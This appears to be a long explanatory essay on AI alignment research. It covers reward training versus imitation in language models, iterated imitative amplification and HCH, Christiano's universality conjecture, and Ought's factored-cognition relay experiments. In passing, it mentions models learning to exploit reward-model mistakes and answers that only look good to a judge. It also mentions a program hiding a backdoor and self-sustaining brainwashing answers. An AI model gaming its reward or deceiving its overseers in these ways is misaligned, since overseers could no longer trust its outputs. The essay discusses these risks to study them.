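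Most of these experiments used models with between one and 32 billion parameters. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied reward training to a base model with a trillion parameters. It reports an early "discovery" phase that expanded the range of problems the model could solve, followed by a longer "sharpening" phase that made it better at solving them. The trillion-parameter model learned from fewer examples than one with 104 billion parameters and reached a higher level. But Tang and colleagues describe the first phase as unlocking "dormant pathways", so even they seem to think the base model already contained much of what the reward training brought out.

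As of late 2026, the evidence is fairly consistent that standard reinforcement learning recipes mainly make small models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. There is also fairly good evidence that longer or better-targeted training can do more, particularly where the base model starts out weak. Researchers still disagree about how much more, and about whether combining familiar steps into longer solutions should count as a new ability. That last question may not matter to someone who needs a problem solved, since a model that finds a correct proof on the first attempt is more useful than one that needs 256 attempts.

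### Imitating a stronger model

Language models can also learn by imitating other language models. In 2023, many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning open models on its replies. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that this improved the open models' style and instruction-following but did little for their accuracy in facts, programming or problem solving. Paid human judges had trouble noticing the remaining gap with ChatGPT, so they overrated the open models.

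Imitation produced much better results in 2025. DeepSeek trained smaller models to reproduce long solutions written by its R1 model. Guo and colleagues report that these smaller models reasoned better than the versions their original developers had fine-tuned. Yue and colleagues compared one of them, a seven-billion-parameter model, with its base model and a reward-trained version of that base. The imitation-trained model stayed well ahead of the base model however many attempts each had, while the reward-trained version lost its advantage as the number of attempts grew.

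The content of the examples probably explains much of the change. A student model that sees only a question and the answer "204" has to work out the method or memorise the number. A written-out solution divides the method into steps, each much easier to predict from the ones before. The open models of 2025 also had better pretraining than those of 2023, and the later tests concentrated on mathematics, so the comparison isn't controlled.

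Imitation therefore taught the smaller model things that the reward alone didn't. This is consistent with the ceiling argument, because the demonstrator, R1, was much stronger than the student and had gained its own abilities partly from rewards. This also matters for safety, because a developer who wants an imitator to do only what people do can't count on that after training it on the output of a system optimized for high reward.

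Tang and colleagues used imitation after reward training had left their model's reasoning long and repetitive. They collected the model's shortest correct solutions, had it remove the redundant parts, and trained the original base model to imitate the result. The base model acquired the reasoning ability without the excess length and repetition, and was ready for another round of reward training. As in AlphaGo Zero, where the network learned to imitate its own search, imitation preserved what another process had produced.

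### Whether human data has reached its limit

David Silver, AlphaGo's lead developer, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a new generation of AI agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, quotes their view that in mathematics, coding and science, knowledge from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit". In a Heidelberg talk reported by Physics World, Silver said that giving a system what people already know doesn't address how it could learn to solve problems for itself.

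The argument resembles the one for self-play in Go. A fixed collection of human text contains only what people have recorded, and a model that has learned most of it gains little from further training on it. A system that acts and observes the results produces new data, which can improve as the system does. Guo and colleagues predict something similar for any task with a reliable automatic check, however hard the task is for people.

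The best reply is that this experience has so far helped only models that had already learned from people. Guo and colleagues themselves conclude that base models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computation unlock it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model supplied 96 per cent of the tokens. This fits Byrnes's view that current models owe most of their abilities to imitation.

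Such percentages can mislead, because a small part of the training can still determine the result. R1-Zero's base model would have stayed at about 16 per cent on the AIME without the reward. Without pretraining, the model would have produced random text, earned no rewards for right answers and learned no mathematics. Both stages were necessary, so there is no sensible way to divide the credit for the final 77.9 per cent between them.

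The reply is more convincing for tasks whose results can't be checked reliably. For writing and similar tasks, Guo and colleagues relied on examples prepared by people and rewards from a model of human preferences. They used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reward training, because with more steps the model might learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Human data is still the main guide to quality in such tasks.

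Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to use no human data. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of its investors, describes a plan to use reinforcement learning with no pretraining. If the plan produced a capable scientist or mathematician, it would show that the reply applies only to today's methods. The company will have to find rewards that a system can earn before it knows anything. Go provides such rewards because one player wins even when both move at random, but a program that writes random symbols will almost never write a proof.

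## Imitating a person who has help from copies of the model

AlphaGo Zero kept improving because its network guided the search that it learned to copy. Imitative amplification replaces the search with a person. The person answers questions with help from the current model, a new model learns to imitate those answers, and the person then gets help from the new model.

Hubinger writes Amp(*M*) for the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model *M*, and calls Amp the amplification operator. In the simplest version, the first model, *M*₁, imitates the person working alone, and each later model *M*ₙ₊₁ imitates Amp(*M*ₙ). Training uses no reward and no list of correct answers. The person doesn't have to answer every training question, because a model that imitates her well can answer some in her place.

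### Three rounds with one question

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transport. Suppose a person has one hour per question and can ask the model ten sub-questions.

1. The untrained model's answers are useless, so the person compares the designs on her own. *M*₁ learns to give an answer that stands for one hour of human work.
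2. The person asks *M*₁ ten sub-questions, such as what each design would cost and which passengers it would serve badly, and combines the answers. The result stands for 11 hours, her own and one for each sub-question. *M*₂ learns to give such an answer directly.
3. The person puts the ten sub-questions to *M*₂. Its answer about cost now draws on ten smaller questions, such as what similar projects cost elsewhere. The result stands for 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 hours, and *M*₃ learns to imitate it.

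After *n* rounds, an answer represents (10ⁿ − 1)/9 hours of human work. In the sixth round that is 111,111 hours, or about 55 working years, although nobody has spent more than an hour on any question. The developer still has to collect many examples in each round, including examples of the sub-questions, because the model will have to answer those too.

These figures count the work behind an answer, and more work may not make the answer better. Christiano and colleagues argue that the help can be quite inefficient, since ten copies that together do only 10 per cent better than one still give the model something to learn from. But the model improves only if imitation loses less than the help gained. If performance rises by 10 per cent with help and then falls by 5 per cent in imitation, it grows by 4.5 per cent a round. If it falls by 10 per cent in imitation, the model gets about 1 per cent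 worse each round (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99).

Mistakes also spread upwards. Suppose each act of imitation has an independent 1 per cent chance of introducing a mistake, and any mistake spoils every answer that depends on it. *M*₃'s answer depends on 111 acts of imitation, including its own, so it would be right only 33 per cent of the time (0.99¹¹¹ ≈ 0.33). The person could catch some mistakes by asking for the same information in two ways, but that would use up some of her ten sub-questions.

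### HCH, the limit of the process

If the model imitated perfectly and the rounds went on forever, it would end up answering every question exactly as the person would with its help. In symbols, *M* = Amp(*M*). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano 2018, first posted in 2016) describes a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on.

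Hubinger notes that training would reach HCH only with unlimited data, model size and training time, so HCH is a target for training that nobody could actually build. A real system is also limited by what it can learn. Christiano says a version of HCH built from a particular prediction algorithm can't be more capable than that algorithm, and he suspects it would be less capable. By the sixth round, the model would have to directly produce an answer that represents 55 years of work. The two-hop experiments give some reason to doubt that it could, because models often failed to combine even two facts without writing out the step between them.

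Readers of Christiano's post asked how the chain of Hughs could end. If every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, nobody does any work. One commenter suggested that Hugh should answer the questions he can and split the rest. To prove a theorem, for example, he might ask for three smaller results that together would be enough to prove it. The copies would split those requests again until each piece was simple enough to prove directly. The proofs would then pass back up to the first Hugh.

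If the questions don't keep getting simpler, the equation *M* = Amp(*M*) can have many solutions. Suppose every Hugh repeats whatever answer the machine gives him. Then a machine that always answers "yes" satisfies the equation, and so does one that always answers "no". A commenter raised a worse possibility, an answer that brainwashes its readers into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that in such cases the definition doesn't specify a single HCH, and that developers would need extra work to rule out bad solutions.

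### Teams, long thinking and strong HCH

An HCH tree resembles a company in which managers delegate work, but it would be easier to run in some respects. Christiano and colleagues mention that the copies have no conflicting interests or office politics, and that they can work one after another when a task is hard to do in parallel. However, like the thousand identical lawyers, the copies lack the variety of a real workforce. They also can't talk freely, because each sees only her own question and the answers to her sub-questions, while an employee can call a colleague or remember last year's project.

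HCH also differs from one person thinking for 111 hours. That person would remember in the last hour why she had rejected an idea in the twentieth. In a tree, 111 people each work for one hour, and what they learn is lost unless they write it down for someone else. The time each person spends waiting for her helpers also doesn't count toward her hour.

Ought studied how to combine short pieces of human thinking. Its *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* treats a chain of workers as a separate scheme, in which each worker has 15 minutes and leaves notes for the next. An HCH tree can contain such chains, since a person can put her notes into a sub-question, but the next person must have time to read them.

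In the basic version, often called weak HCH, people exchange only ordinary text that is short enough for one person to read and write. Strong HCH also lets them pass on pointers to stored work. Ought uses 351 × 5019 as an example. A person might ask one helper for 300 × 5019 and another for 50 × 5019, then add their answers to 5019 to get 1,761,669. With a pointer, she could ask for "300 × #1", where #1 refers to the stored number 5019. Her helper could open #1 or pass it on without opening it.

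Unlike a four-digit number, a list of a million items is too long for anyone to read in 15 minutes, so a person could look at a small part of it and pass on pointers to the rest. Pointers can also refer to helpers, which lets a person ask a follow-up question of someone who already knows the background. A real person can't return to an earlier state of mind, so Ought suggests having another worker answer from the original helper's notes.

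### An experiment with a scripted expert

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial tasks.

| Task | Question | How the expert splits it |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after *k* repeats of the same shuffle? | Do half the shuffles, then the other half |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from earlier variables? | Find the values of the variables in its definition |
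| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains *x*? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point |
| Wildcard search | What is the total value of all binary strings that fit a pattern such as 0??1?0? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the totals |
| Shortest path | How many steps does it take to get from *x* to *y* in a network? | Find the first point on the way, then ask for the distance from there |

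A hand-written program stood in for the human expert. It could look up single facts, such as where one shuffle moves an item, and put sub-questions to the model, which at first answered at random. Training ran four processes at the same time:

1. The script answered questions with the model's help, and the researchers recorded its steps.
2. A second network learned to predict those steps.
3. The second network took the script's place and answered many more questions with the model's help.
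4. The model learned to predict the resulting answers from the questions and the data they were about.

To follow an item through 13 shuffles, the script queries the model for the item's position after six shuffles, queries it again for the position after six more, and looks up the last shuffle. Look-ups alone are enough for two or three shuffles. Once the model has learned those cases, the script can use it to handle four to seven shuffles, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63. The model was always less accurate than the assisted expert it copied, but the assisted expert kept improving.

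The shortest-path task shows how looking up facts can guide this process toward correct answers. To find the first point on the way from *x* to *y*, the script asks the model that same question, without making it any simpler. It also gets another suggestion, sometimes a random neighbour of *x*, and checks whether each point is next to *x*. If both are, it asks which is closer to *y*. If the script just repeated the model's reply, any answer could sustain itself, as with the Hughs who repeat their machine.

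The researchers also trained models on correct answers by ordinary supervised learning. Amplification solved the tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 consultations with the scripted expert, depending on the task. If each consultation took a person five minutes, 24,000 would take about one working year, and ten million answers at the same rate would take more than 400 years. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to require many more consultations.

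In the shuffling task, the script alone could handle only two or three shuffles, but the model learned to handle longer sequences without being given the correct answers. An imitator can therefore surpass its unaided demonstrator without a reward. The model did not surpass the whole tree, however, because the script's rules already contained a complete method. A computer that followed them through every level would also have reached the right answers, though less efficiently.

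These tasks are unusually easy to split. The researchers knew exact rules for splitting them, each sub-answer was a single item or number, and every look-up was correct. The transport question has none of these advantages. Planners may disagree about how to divide it, and a short answer about cost leaves out most of what its writer knew. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn from the messier way people would split them.

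### What a tree could compute in theory

Complexity theory suggests that a tree of people who each do only an hour's work could solve problems that are hard for one person, though only under very generous assumptions. The theory sorts problems into classes by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the question. The class P contains problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE limits memory in the same way but allows any amount of time.

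In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger makes three assumptions:

- The person can solve any problem in P, but nothing harder.
- The model matches its training target perfectly, however much computation that takes.
- The person can consult the model as she works, and its answers arrive at once.

Imitating the person alone would then reach only P. Hubinger proves that weak HCH reaches PSPACE by having the people simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following fixed rules. One person receives a description of the tape and the machine's current state. She carries out a single step, writes down the new tape, and asks the model for the final result. The model imitates another person who carries out the next step and asks the model in turn. Eventually someone sees the machine stop, and the result passes back up the chain.

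Each person's work is easy because the tape is fairly short, but the chain can be extremely long. A tape with 100 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible contents, and the machine may go through a large share of them before it stops.

In *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), Hubinger extends the result to problems that take exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps for a question of length *n*. The tape may be too long to write out, so each person answers a question about one cell at one moment. The answer depends on only a few facts about the moment before, which she can ask the model for. The numbers in her questions stay short, since even 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits. Strong HCH reaches a larger class, R, which contains every yes-or-no problem that some program is certain to solve eventually. It can do this because its members can use pointers to pass on a tape of any length.

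These proofs set a minimum for what a perfect HCH can do, but they neither guarantee nor limit what a real tree can do. A tree ten levels deep in which everyone above the bottom level asks ten questions contains more than a billion people, but with the PSPACE strategy it would get through only about ten steps of the machine. A single mistake in a chain of steps can also spoil the result. If people made an average of one mistake in every million steps, a chain of ten million steps would be free of mistakes about once in 22,000 attempts.

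Complexity classes also describe how difficulty grows as a problem gets larger, so they don't show how hard a particular problem is. A commenter on Hubinger's first post pointed out that people can solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten conditions, even though most computer scientists believe puzzles of this type are outside P. Multiplying a trillion numbers is in P, but nobody can do it by hand.

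The people in the proofs also need to know in advance which program solves the problem, and an ordinary computer could run that program without them. The proofs therefore show that dividing work into short steps doesn't in itself stop a group from computing something. They don't show whether people could find useful steps for a new scientific problem, and Hubinger says the performance competitiveness of imitative amplification depends on this.

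Another commenter argued that if some problems in PSPACE lie outside P, no physical machine can become the perfect model that the proofs describe, so arguments that this model would be safe don't automatically apply to a real one. Hubinger replied that the proofs are something like analogies, which help people understand how powerful different proposals are in theory.

### The same loop without a winner

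Christiano compared amplification with game search in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). In the question-answering version of the loop, the person's sub-questions take the place of the 1,600 steps of search that AlphaGo Zero runs before each move.

Christiano is interested in this loop mainly for safety. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that tracks what people care about, and it isn't clear where to get one. The loop needs only a way to improve the current policy. A tree search that pursued a simple goal in the real world would be unsafe, but letting a well-meaning person think for longer might improve her answers without changing her aims.

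AlphaGo Zero has an outside check that HCH and the question-answering model lack. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post, observed that someone eventually wins each game, which keeps the network grounded in reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, suggested that amplification also has contact with reality when a person answers without help. Steiner agreed that this holds when collecting training data, but replied that even a simulated game between players who move at random produces a winner.

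Suppose AlphaGo Zero overrates a particular corner sequence. It will play the sequence, lose more often than it predicted, and learn to rate those positions lower. Now suppose a transport planner always expects 30 per cent more passengers than a new line will attract. Every copy of her makes the same error, so comparing their answers won't reveal it. The model learns the error too, and its training loss stays low because it predicts her answers correctly. Further rounds won't remove the error unless someone thinks to check how past forecasts turned out and has access to the records.

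Real results could provide an outside check, but Christiano and colleagues note that information about a transport system's long-term health takes ten years to arrive. HCH can't provide the check either. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* explains that developers can't train a model on HCH's scores for the model's answers, because they can't find out what those scores would be.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that, for many important applications, developers would learn a reward from the assisted person's judgements and train the model to maximise it. The model would then no longer be limited to imitating the assisted person. It might find better answers than she would have written, but it might also find answers that only look good to her.

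## Whether many short pieces of human thinking add up to expertise

A tree of people who each work for an hour can go beyond what one person can do only if they can divide hard problems into pieces that take an hour or less. Hubinger's complexity proofs don't settle whether they can, because the people in them already know which step to carry out. Christiano calls the property HCH would need "universality". In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), he asks whether large enough teams of people can carry out any reasoning, however complicated, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but are beyond human understanding.

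### What the conjecture claims

Christiano's definition compares a question-answering system, such as HCH, with any other computation, such as a chess program or a trained neural network. An observer can find out what HCH believes by asking it. A chess program doesn't answer questions, so the observer has to infer its beliefs, for example by assuming that it is trying to win and working out what it must expect its move to achieve. To meet the definition, HCH has to be better informed than the other computation under every reasonable way of inferring that computation's beliefs.

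"Better informed" can't mean more accurate on every question, because even someone who learns a true fact will become less accurate about a few things by bad luck. Christiano relies instead on the judgement of an outside observer. Let E¹ stand for HCH's estimates, E² for the program's and E for the observer's. HCH dominates the program if, for every bounded quantity *X* and every simple enough fact Φ about the two sets of estimates,

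E[*X* | Φ] = E[E¹[*X*] | Φ].

HCH dominates the program if the observer agrees with HCH whatever the observer learns about the two sets of estimates. Suppose HCH estimates a 30 per cent chance that a bridge will fail and the program estimates 80 per cent. If HCH dominates, an observer who hears both figures will say 30 per cent. If the observer would say 40 per cent, the program's estimate contains information that HCH's lacks.

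No tree of fixed size can dominate every computation, so Christiano lets the tree grow with the computation it has to match. His target, given in a reply to a comment, is for HCH with advice and a budget of *kn* to dominate HCH with no advice and a budget of *n*, for some constant *k* greater than 1. The advice is the text HCH would rate as most informative about the question. If *k* were 3, a tree with advice and 3,000 hours of work would dominate one with 1,000 hours and no advice. If the factor rose with the size of the problem instead, HCH would fall further behind on the hardest problems.

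A universal HCH would have to notice what a program had found as well as match its answers. If the program designed a computer with a hidden way in for attackers, for example, HCH should know about it. In theory, HCH could match any program's answers by carrying out its steps by hand, without anyone understanding what the program was doing, but those answers would be no more trustworthy than the program's.

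### Why short pieces might be enough

A mathematician who spends a year on a problem works for a few hours at a time, then continues from her notes and her memory. If she could write down everything that mattered at the end of each hour, someone else could read it and carry on, and a year's work would become a chain of about 2,000 one-hour pieces. Science already works partly like this, since researchers build on papers by people they have never met.

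Some work doesn't even need a chain. Suppose a health service has 300 possible sites for a hospital and cares about 20 features of each. Without anyone spending more than an hour, 6,000 people can each check one feature of one site, another 300 can each combine the findings on one site, and 299 pairwise comparisons, in nine rounds, will identify the best.

Christiano's own argument concerns programs that developers find by searching for ones that predict past data well. Such a program might make short deductions from premises like "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". People in the tree could follow these deductions and check how well the premises explain the data. If they first thought a premise had a one in 1,000 chance of being true, and the data were 100,000 times as probable if it was true as if it was false, they should end up about 99 per cent sure of it. They could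 then draw the program's other conclusions themselves.

This depends on how much each person can pass on to the next. If each person works for an hour and adds a minute of reading for everyone who comes later, the 61st person will spend the whole hour reading. Summaries keep the notes short, but whoever writes a summary has to know what later workers will need.

### Flashes of insight

Some solutions seem to arrive all at once. A mathematician getting on a bus may see how to finish a proof and be unable to say what led her to it. Critics of HCH argue that a tree of people can't reproduce such an insight if nobody can describe the steps, and that some of the most valuable problems may require one.

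A sudden idea takes only a moment, though, so it doesn't need to be split among people. Anyone in the tree can have one during their own hour, and with enough people, someone is likely to have even a rare idea. If an hour's thought has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the right idea, 50,000 independent attempts have a 99 per cent chance of producing it at least once. Identical copies would have to start from different hints for their attempts to be independent, and someone would have to recognise the right idea among tens of thousands of wrong ones.

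This reply is weaker for ideas that come only after long immersion. The mathematician on the bus may have spent three weeks on failed attempts that a fresh worker has not made. A systematic search could replace her intuition by testing ways of combining every pair of known facts, but 100,000 relevant facts form about five billion pairs, which would take 2.5 million working years to test at an hour per pair.

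Christiano is more worried about programs whose reasoning works but has no explanation that people can follow. His most detailed example is a program that makes forecasts, such as whether the stock market will rise today, by filling in a large table of numbers according to a mathematical rule. One entry is the forecast. The others may contain accurate information too, perhaps about which banks are in trouble, but they have no labels. People in the tree could easily learn from the program's record that its forecasts are good. To get all the information in the table, they would also have to work out what the other entries mean, by trying out labels until one set explained both the table's pattern and the accuracy of its forecasts.

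Christiano hopes that finding the labels would not be much harder than finding the program, but he calls this discussion speculative. An understandable argument for why a method works may be much longer than the method itself, and he doubts that every good method has such an argument.

### Quantum physics in one-hour pieces

Experts often need years of practice, and an hour's reading can't replace it. Suppose everyone in a tree of people knows school mathematics and can use a library, but has never studied quantum physics.

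They could still answer many textbook questions, such as what the lowest energy is for an electron trapped in a one-dimensional box one nanometre wide. The first person asks which formula applies, and a helper finds *h*²/(8*mL*²) in a textbook. Other helpers look up Planck's constant *h* and the electron's mass *m*, and another does the arithmetic with the width *L*. Nobody needs to know what the formula means to get the answer, which is about 0.38 electronvolts.

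A research question is much harder for people who each have only an hour. Suppose someone asks why a new material stops superconducting at a lower temperature than theory predicts. No book contains the answer, so the first person asks what a physicist would need to know and gets a list of topics, such as how electrons form pairs and how defects disturb a crystal. Each explanation uses terms that also need explaining, and each has to make sense to a reader with one hour and no university mathematics. Physics students spend years on this material and do thousands of exercises. In doing so, they develop a sense of which plausible explanation deserves attention, which even a professor would find hard to write down.

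The simplest solution is to fill the tree with physicists. HCH can use experts by definition, so everyone in the tree could have 20 years of experience before their hour begins. A team of different specialists could also replace each person. This gives the tree expertise that somebody already has, but it doesn't help with a field that nobody has learned yet. Physicists took about 25 years to get from Max Planck's first quantum hypothesis in 1900 to quantum mechanics. In a tree of physicists from 1900, everyone would start their hour knowing only the physics of 1900 and would have to learn all the new ideas from notes before adding to them. Byrnes makes a similar objection to language models with frozen weights.

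Experts may also lose some of their skill when they see only a small part of a task. A radiologist might notice at a glance that a chest X-ray looks wrong. If a hundred radiologists each saw one small square of it, none could compare the left lung with the right. The same may be true of knowing how to be helpful. *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano's contest for criticisms of his approach, awarded $5,000 for a post by Wei Dai and the surrounding discussion, which raised the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. Corrigibility here roughly means a willingness to help people and accept their corrections.

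Christiano accepts that limiting what a person can read removes know-how that only large inputs bring out. He would still impose the limit, because he expects people to behave badly if they can receive arbitrarily complicated messages. Strictly speaking, the resulting tree can't be universal from the point of view of an observer who has the missing know-how, because a system must know everything an observer knows to dominate from that observer's point of view.

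Developers could instead judge the tree from the point of view of someone who lacks that know-how. Christiano argues that if a person who knew little chemistry would expect an AI system to turn out well, that should be fairly reassuring about its safety. It is less reassuring about performance, because that person would be a poor judge of the system's chemistry.

### Knowing what to ask

Splitting a problem well often takes the understanding that the split was supposed to provide. Someone planning a bridge might give helpers separate questions about cost, traffic and the weight the deck must bear. If she doesn't know that wind can make a deck swing, she won't ask about it, and the bridge could fall down even if every helper answers perfectly.

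She could start by asking how to split the problem, what bridge designers have overlooked in the past and what is missing from her list. She could also give the whole question to several groups that take different approaches, and have other groups criticise their plans, much as scientists do. In an unlimited tree, nearly all the effort could go into such checks.

But each check is also a question that somebody has to answer from what she knows and what she can look up in an hour. If none of the copies has heard of the danger from wind and no book in the library mentions it, adding more copies probably won't reveal it, and nothing in their answers will show that anything is missing.

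One person thinking for 1,000 hours might overlook the wind too, but she can change her plan as she learns. In the 300th hour, she may realise that a lighter deck would be cheaper but would swing more, so she has to consider cost and safety together. In a tree, the helper who works on cost doesn't see what the helper who works on safety has found, and can only mention a doubt in her answer. The person above them can then make a new plan, but repeated planning adds a lot of work. If a problem has five levels, and people at each level need three attempts to split their task well, each with a full set of helpers, the total work rises by a factor of 3⁵, or 243.

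Companies show that people can divide a great deal of complicated work, though employees, unlike the people in HCH, can talk freely and remember earlier projects. HCH would have no office politics, and developers would need to teach a model a good way of splitting problems only once for every copy to use it, whereas a company has to teach its methods to every new employee.

A design with 50 essential parts may fail if the tree can't split one of them, so it isn't enough that people can split most problems. Each example of successful teamwork makes it more plausible that trees would be useful, but such examples can't establish universality.

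### How errors build up

Suppose a person works out an answer in 1,000 steps, all of which must be right, and has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of getting each one right. The answer will be right only 37 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). An imitator that is twice as likely as the person to make a mistake at each step will be right only 14 per cent of the time.

Majority votes can correct most independent errors. If three copies do each step and each is wrong with a probability *p* of 0.001, the chance that at least two are wrong is

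3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.000003.

With three copies voting on each step, the chance of a right answer over 1,000 steps rises to about 99.7 per cent, for three times the work. The work can increase much more if each copy also consults its own helpers. With three votes at each of six levels, the bottom level does 3⁶, or 729, times as much work.

Voting doesn't correct errors that all the copies make. In the next table, each copy still gets 99.9 per cent of steps right, but all three make some of the same errors.

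| Share of errors that all three copies make together | Chance that all 1,000 steps are right |
|---|---|
| None | 99.7% |
| A tenth | 90% |
| Half | 61% |
| All | 37% |

Adding more copies hardly changes the last three rows. It would help more to use people with different training.

An outside check can do better still. If a test catches 99 per cent of all errors, including those the workers share, and the workers correct them, the chance of a right answer rises to about 99 per cent without any voting. Few judgements about a transport plan can be tested this way, but a real plan rarely depends on getting every one of 1,000 steps right. Several lines of evidence often support the same conclusion, so it can still hold if one of them contains a mistake.

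False claims can also spread because people pass on the answers that convince them, so an exciting false argument may travel further up the tree than a dull true one. If everyone has ten helpers and there are six levels of helpers, a million people work at the bottom. If one answer in a million is a false argument that convinces everyone who reads it, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will produce such an argument.

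Christiano thinks this kind of selection among ideas might occur in a large enough group. He also warns that a team may behave badly in unusual situations even if none of its members ever sees anything unusual. People who know about this danger can demand strong evidence for surprising claims, though this will also hold back the true ones.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

Some steps can't begin until others have finished. If a share *s* of the work must happen in sequence and *N* copies can divide the rest evenly, the work goes faster by a factor of

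1 / [*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*].

Under Amdahl's law, the sequential part of a task limits how much faster copies working in parallel can finish it. If a tenth of the work is sequential, ten copies finish 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 copies 9.2 times and 1,000 copies 9.9 times. No number of copies can finish more than ten times as fast, because the sequential tenth still takes as long as before.

The need to do some work in sequence limits how soon an answer arrives, not how good it can be. Suppose a project takes 10,000 hours, of which 1,000 must happen in sequence. Copies working at 100 times human speed could finish the sequential part in ten hours. But if each copy works for only one subjective hour, a thousand copies will have to take up the project in turn, and each may lose some of what the previous one understood.

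Long sequences don't always need many rounds of training. Each round of imitative amplification adds one level to the tree, so if every worker did an hour and passed on the rest, a 1,000-hour chain would need 1,000 rounds. If workers could instead split the chain in half, as the scripted expert did with long shuffles, the length the model could handle would double each round, and ten rounds would be enough (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Splitting works only if a short message can contain everything the second half needs from the first. For a shuffle, that is the position of one item, but for a research project, the message might have to include most of what the workers learned in the first 500 hours.

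### What unlimited size and pointers change

Some of these objections apply to HCH in principle, while others apply only to trees small enough for developers to run. Strong HCH, in which people can pass on pointers to stored work, weakens most of them.

| Objection | Unlimited HCH | A tree of affordable size | Effect of pointers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | Exhaustive search can replace it if people can recognise a right answer | Serious, because the search is too large | Workers can build on a full record of earlier attempts |
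| Expertise | Serious for skills that depend on seeing the whole task | Serious, though hiring experts helps | People can consult any part of a large record, but still can't see it whole |
| Choice of split | Serious if nobody would recognise the missing question | More serious, because new plans are expensive | Helpers can open the original question and object to the split |
| Independent errors | Voting removes them | Voting removes most of them, at a cost | People can trace an error to its source |
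| Shared errors | Serious | Serious | A mistake in stored work can mislead everyone who opens it |
| Sequential work | No delay, because answers arrive at once by definition | Limits speed | Workers can hand on more than they could copy out |

An unlimited tree could also get around the problem of expertise by running, by hand, a program that learns physics for itself. This would remove the ceiling on performance, but also the main reason for using imitation, because the program's methods and aims might not be human even though people carried out every step.

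Pointers pose a milder version of the same risk. Christiano wants to keep each person's inputs simple enough that the person behaves sensibly whatever they read, but someone who can open any stored item may find something nobody planned for. Developers could restrict which items people open, but each restriction would remove some of the context that makes pointers useful.

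## Experiments in splitting problems among people

Supporters and critics of HCH disagree about whether people can divide hard thinking into short pieces. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran several small-scale experiments to test this in 2018 and 2019. According to Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018), the aim was to find out whether people who don't know the larger context can answer difficult questions by each doing a small piece of the thinking. Ought calls this approach factored cognition.

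Each piece of a divided problem should make sense by itself. If the task is a hard physics problem, a person who receives one piece should be able to finish it without seeing the whole problem, or even knowing that it concerns physics. Members of an ordinary team, by contrast, know what the project is for.

Crowdsourcing, in which an organiser gives small tasks to many people online, is closer to Ought's experiments. But *The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016) points out that when the parts of a project depend on one another, as in Wikipedia, a small number of people usually keep track of the whole project. In Ought's experiments, nobody had enough time or information to do that, and the participants had to work out for themselves how to split the problem.

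### Ten minutes per programmer

Ben Goldhaber ran the first large experiment, called Relay, between September and November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a computer program. The first player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A second player, who had seen none of this, then took over for ten minutes, and so on until someone got the right answer.

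One easy puzzle of this kind asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. A good first player might define *w*(*n*, *m*) as the number of ways to write *n* using no number larger than *m*, and note that

*w*(*n*, *m*) = *w*(*n*, *m* − 1) + *w*(*n* − *m*, *m*),

because each sum either avoids *m* or uses it at least once. The next player only has to write a program for *w*(100, 99), which takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of the original puzzle. The answer is 190,569,291.

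In total, 103 volunteer programmers spent about 48 hours working in relays on 40 problems and solved four. One of the four took only three players, who quickly built on each other's work. In another relay, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by 0.00000001, which counted as a failure.

The average problem received 72 minutes of work, and a player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. Many relays would therefore have run out of time even if handing over had not slowed the work. Only 25 of the 40 problems had chains of more than five people. The longest chain had 41 people and lasted almost seven hours, but one wrong line of code remained to the end and probably contributed to the failure. The program had become too large for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes.

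One participant later said that the best hand-overs left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which the participant could finish in ten minutes without understanding the whole problem. The worst left a ten-page document of everything earlier players had tried, which sometimes took the whole turn to read and gave no indication of what to do next. Some players spent their turns tidying the notes and listing next steps, which helped the group but produced no visible progress of their own.

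In a less favourable second-hand account from another participant, the notes were mostly useless, and problems got solved when one talented player ignored them and did everything in a single turn. If this is accurate, even the four successes are little evidence that splitting problems works.

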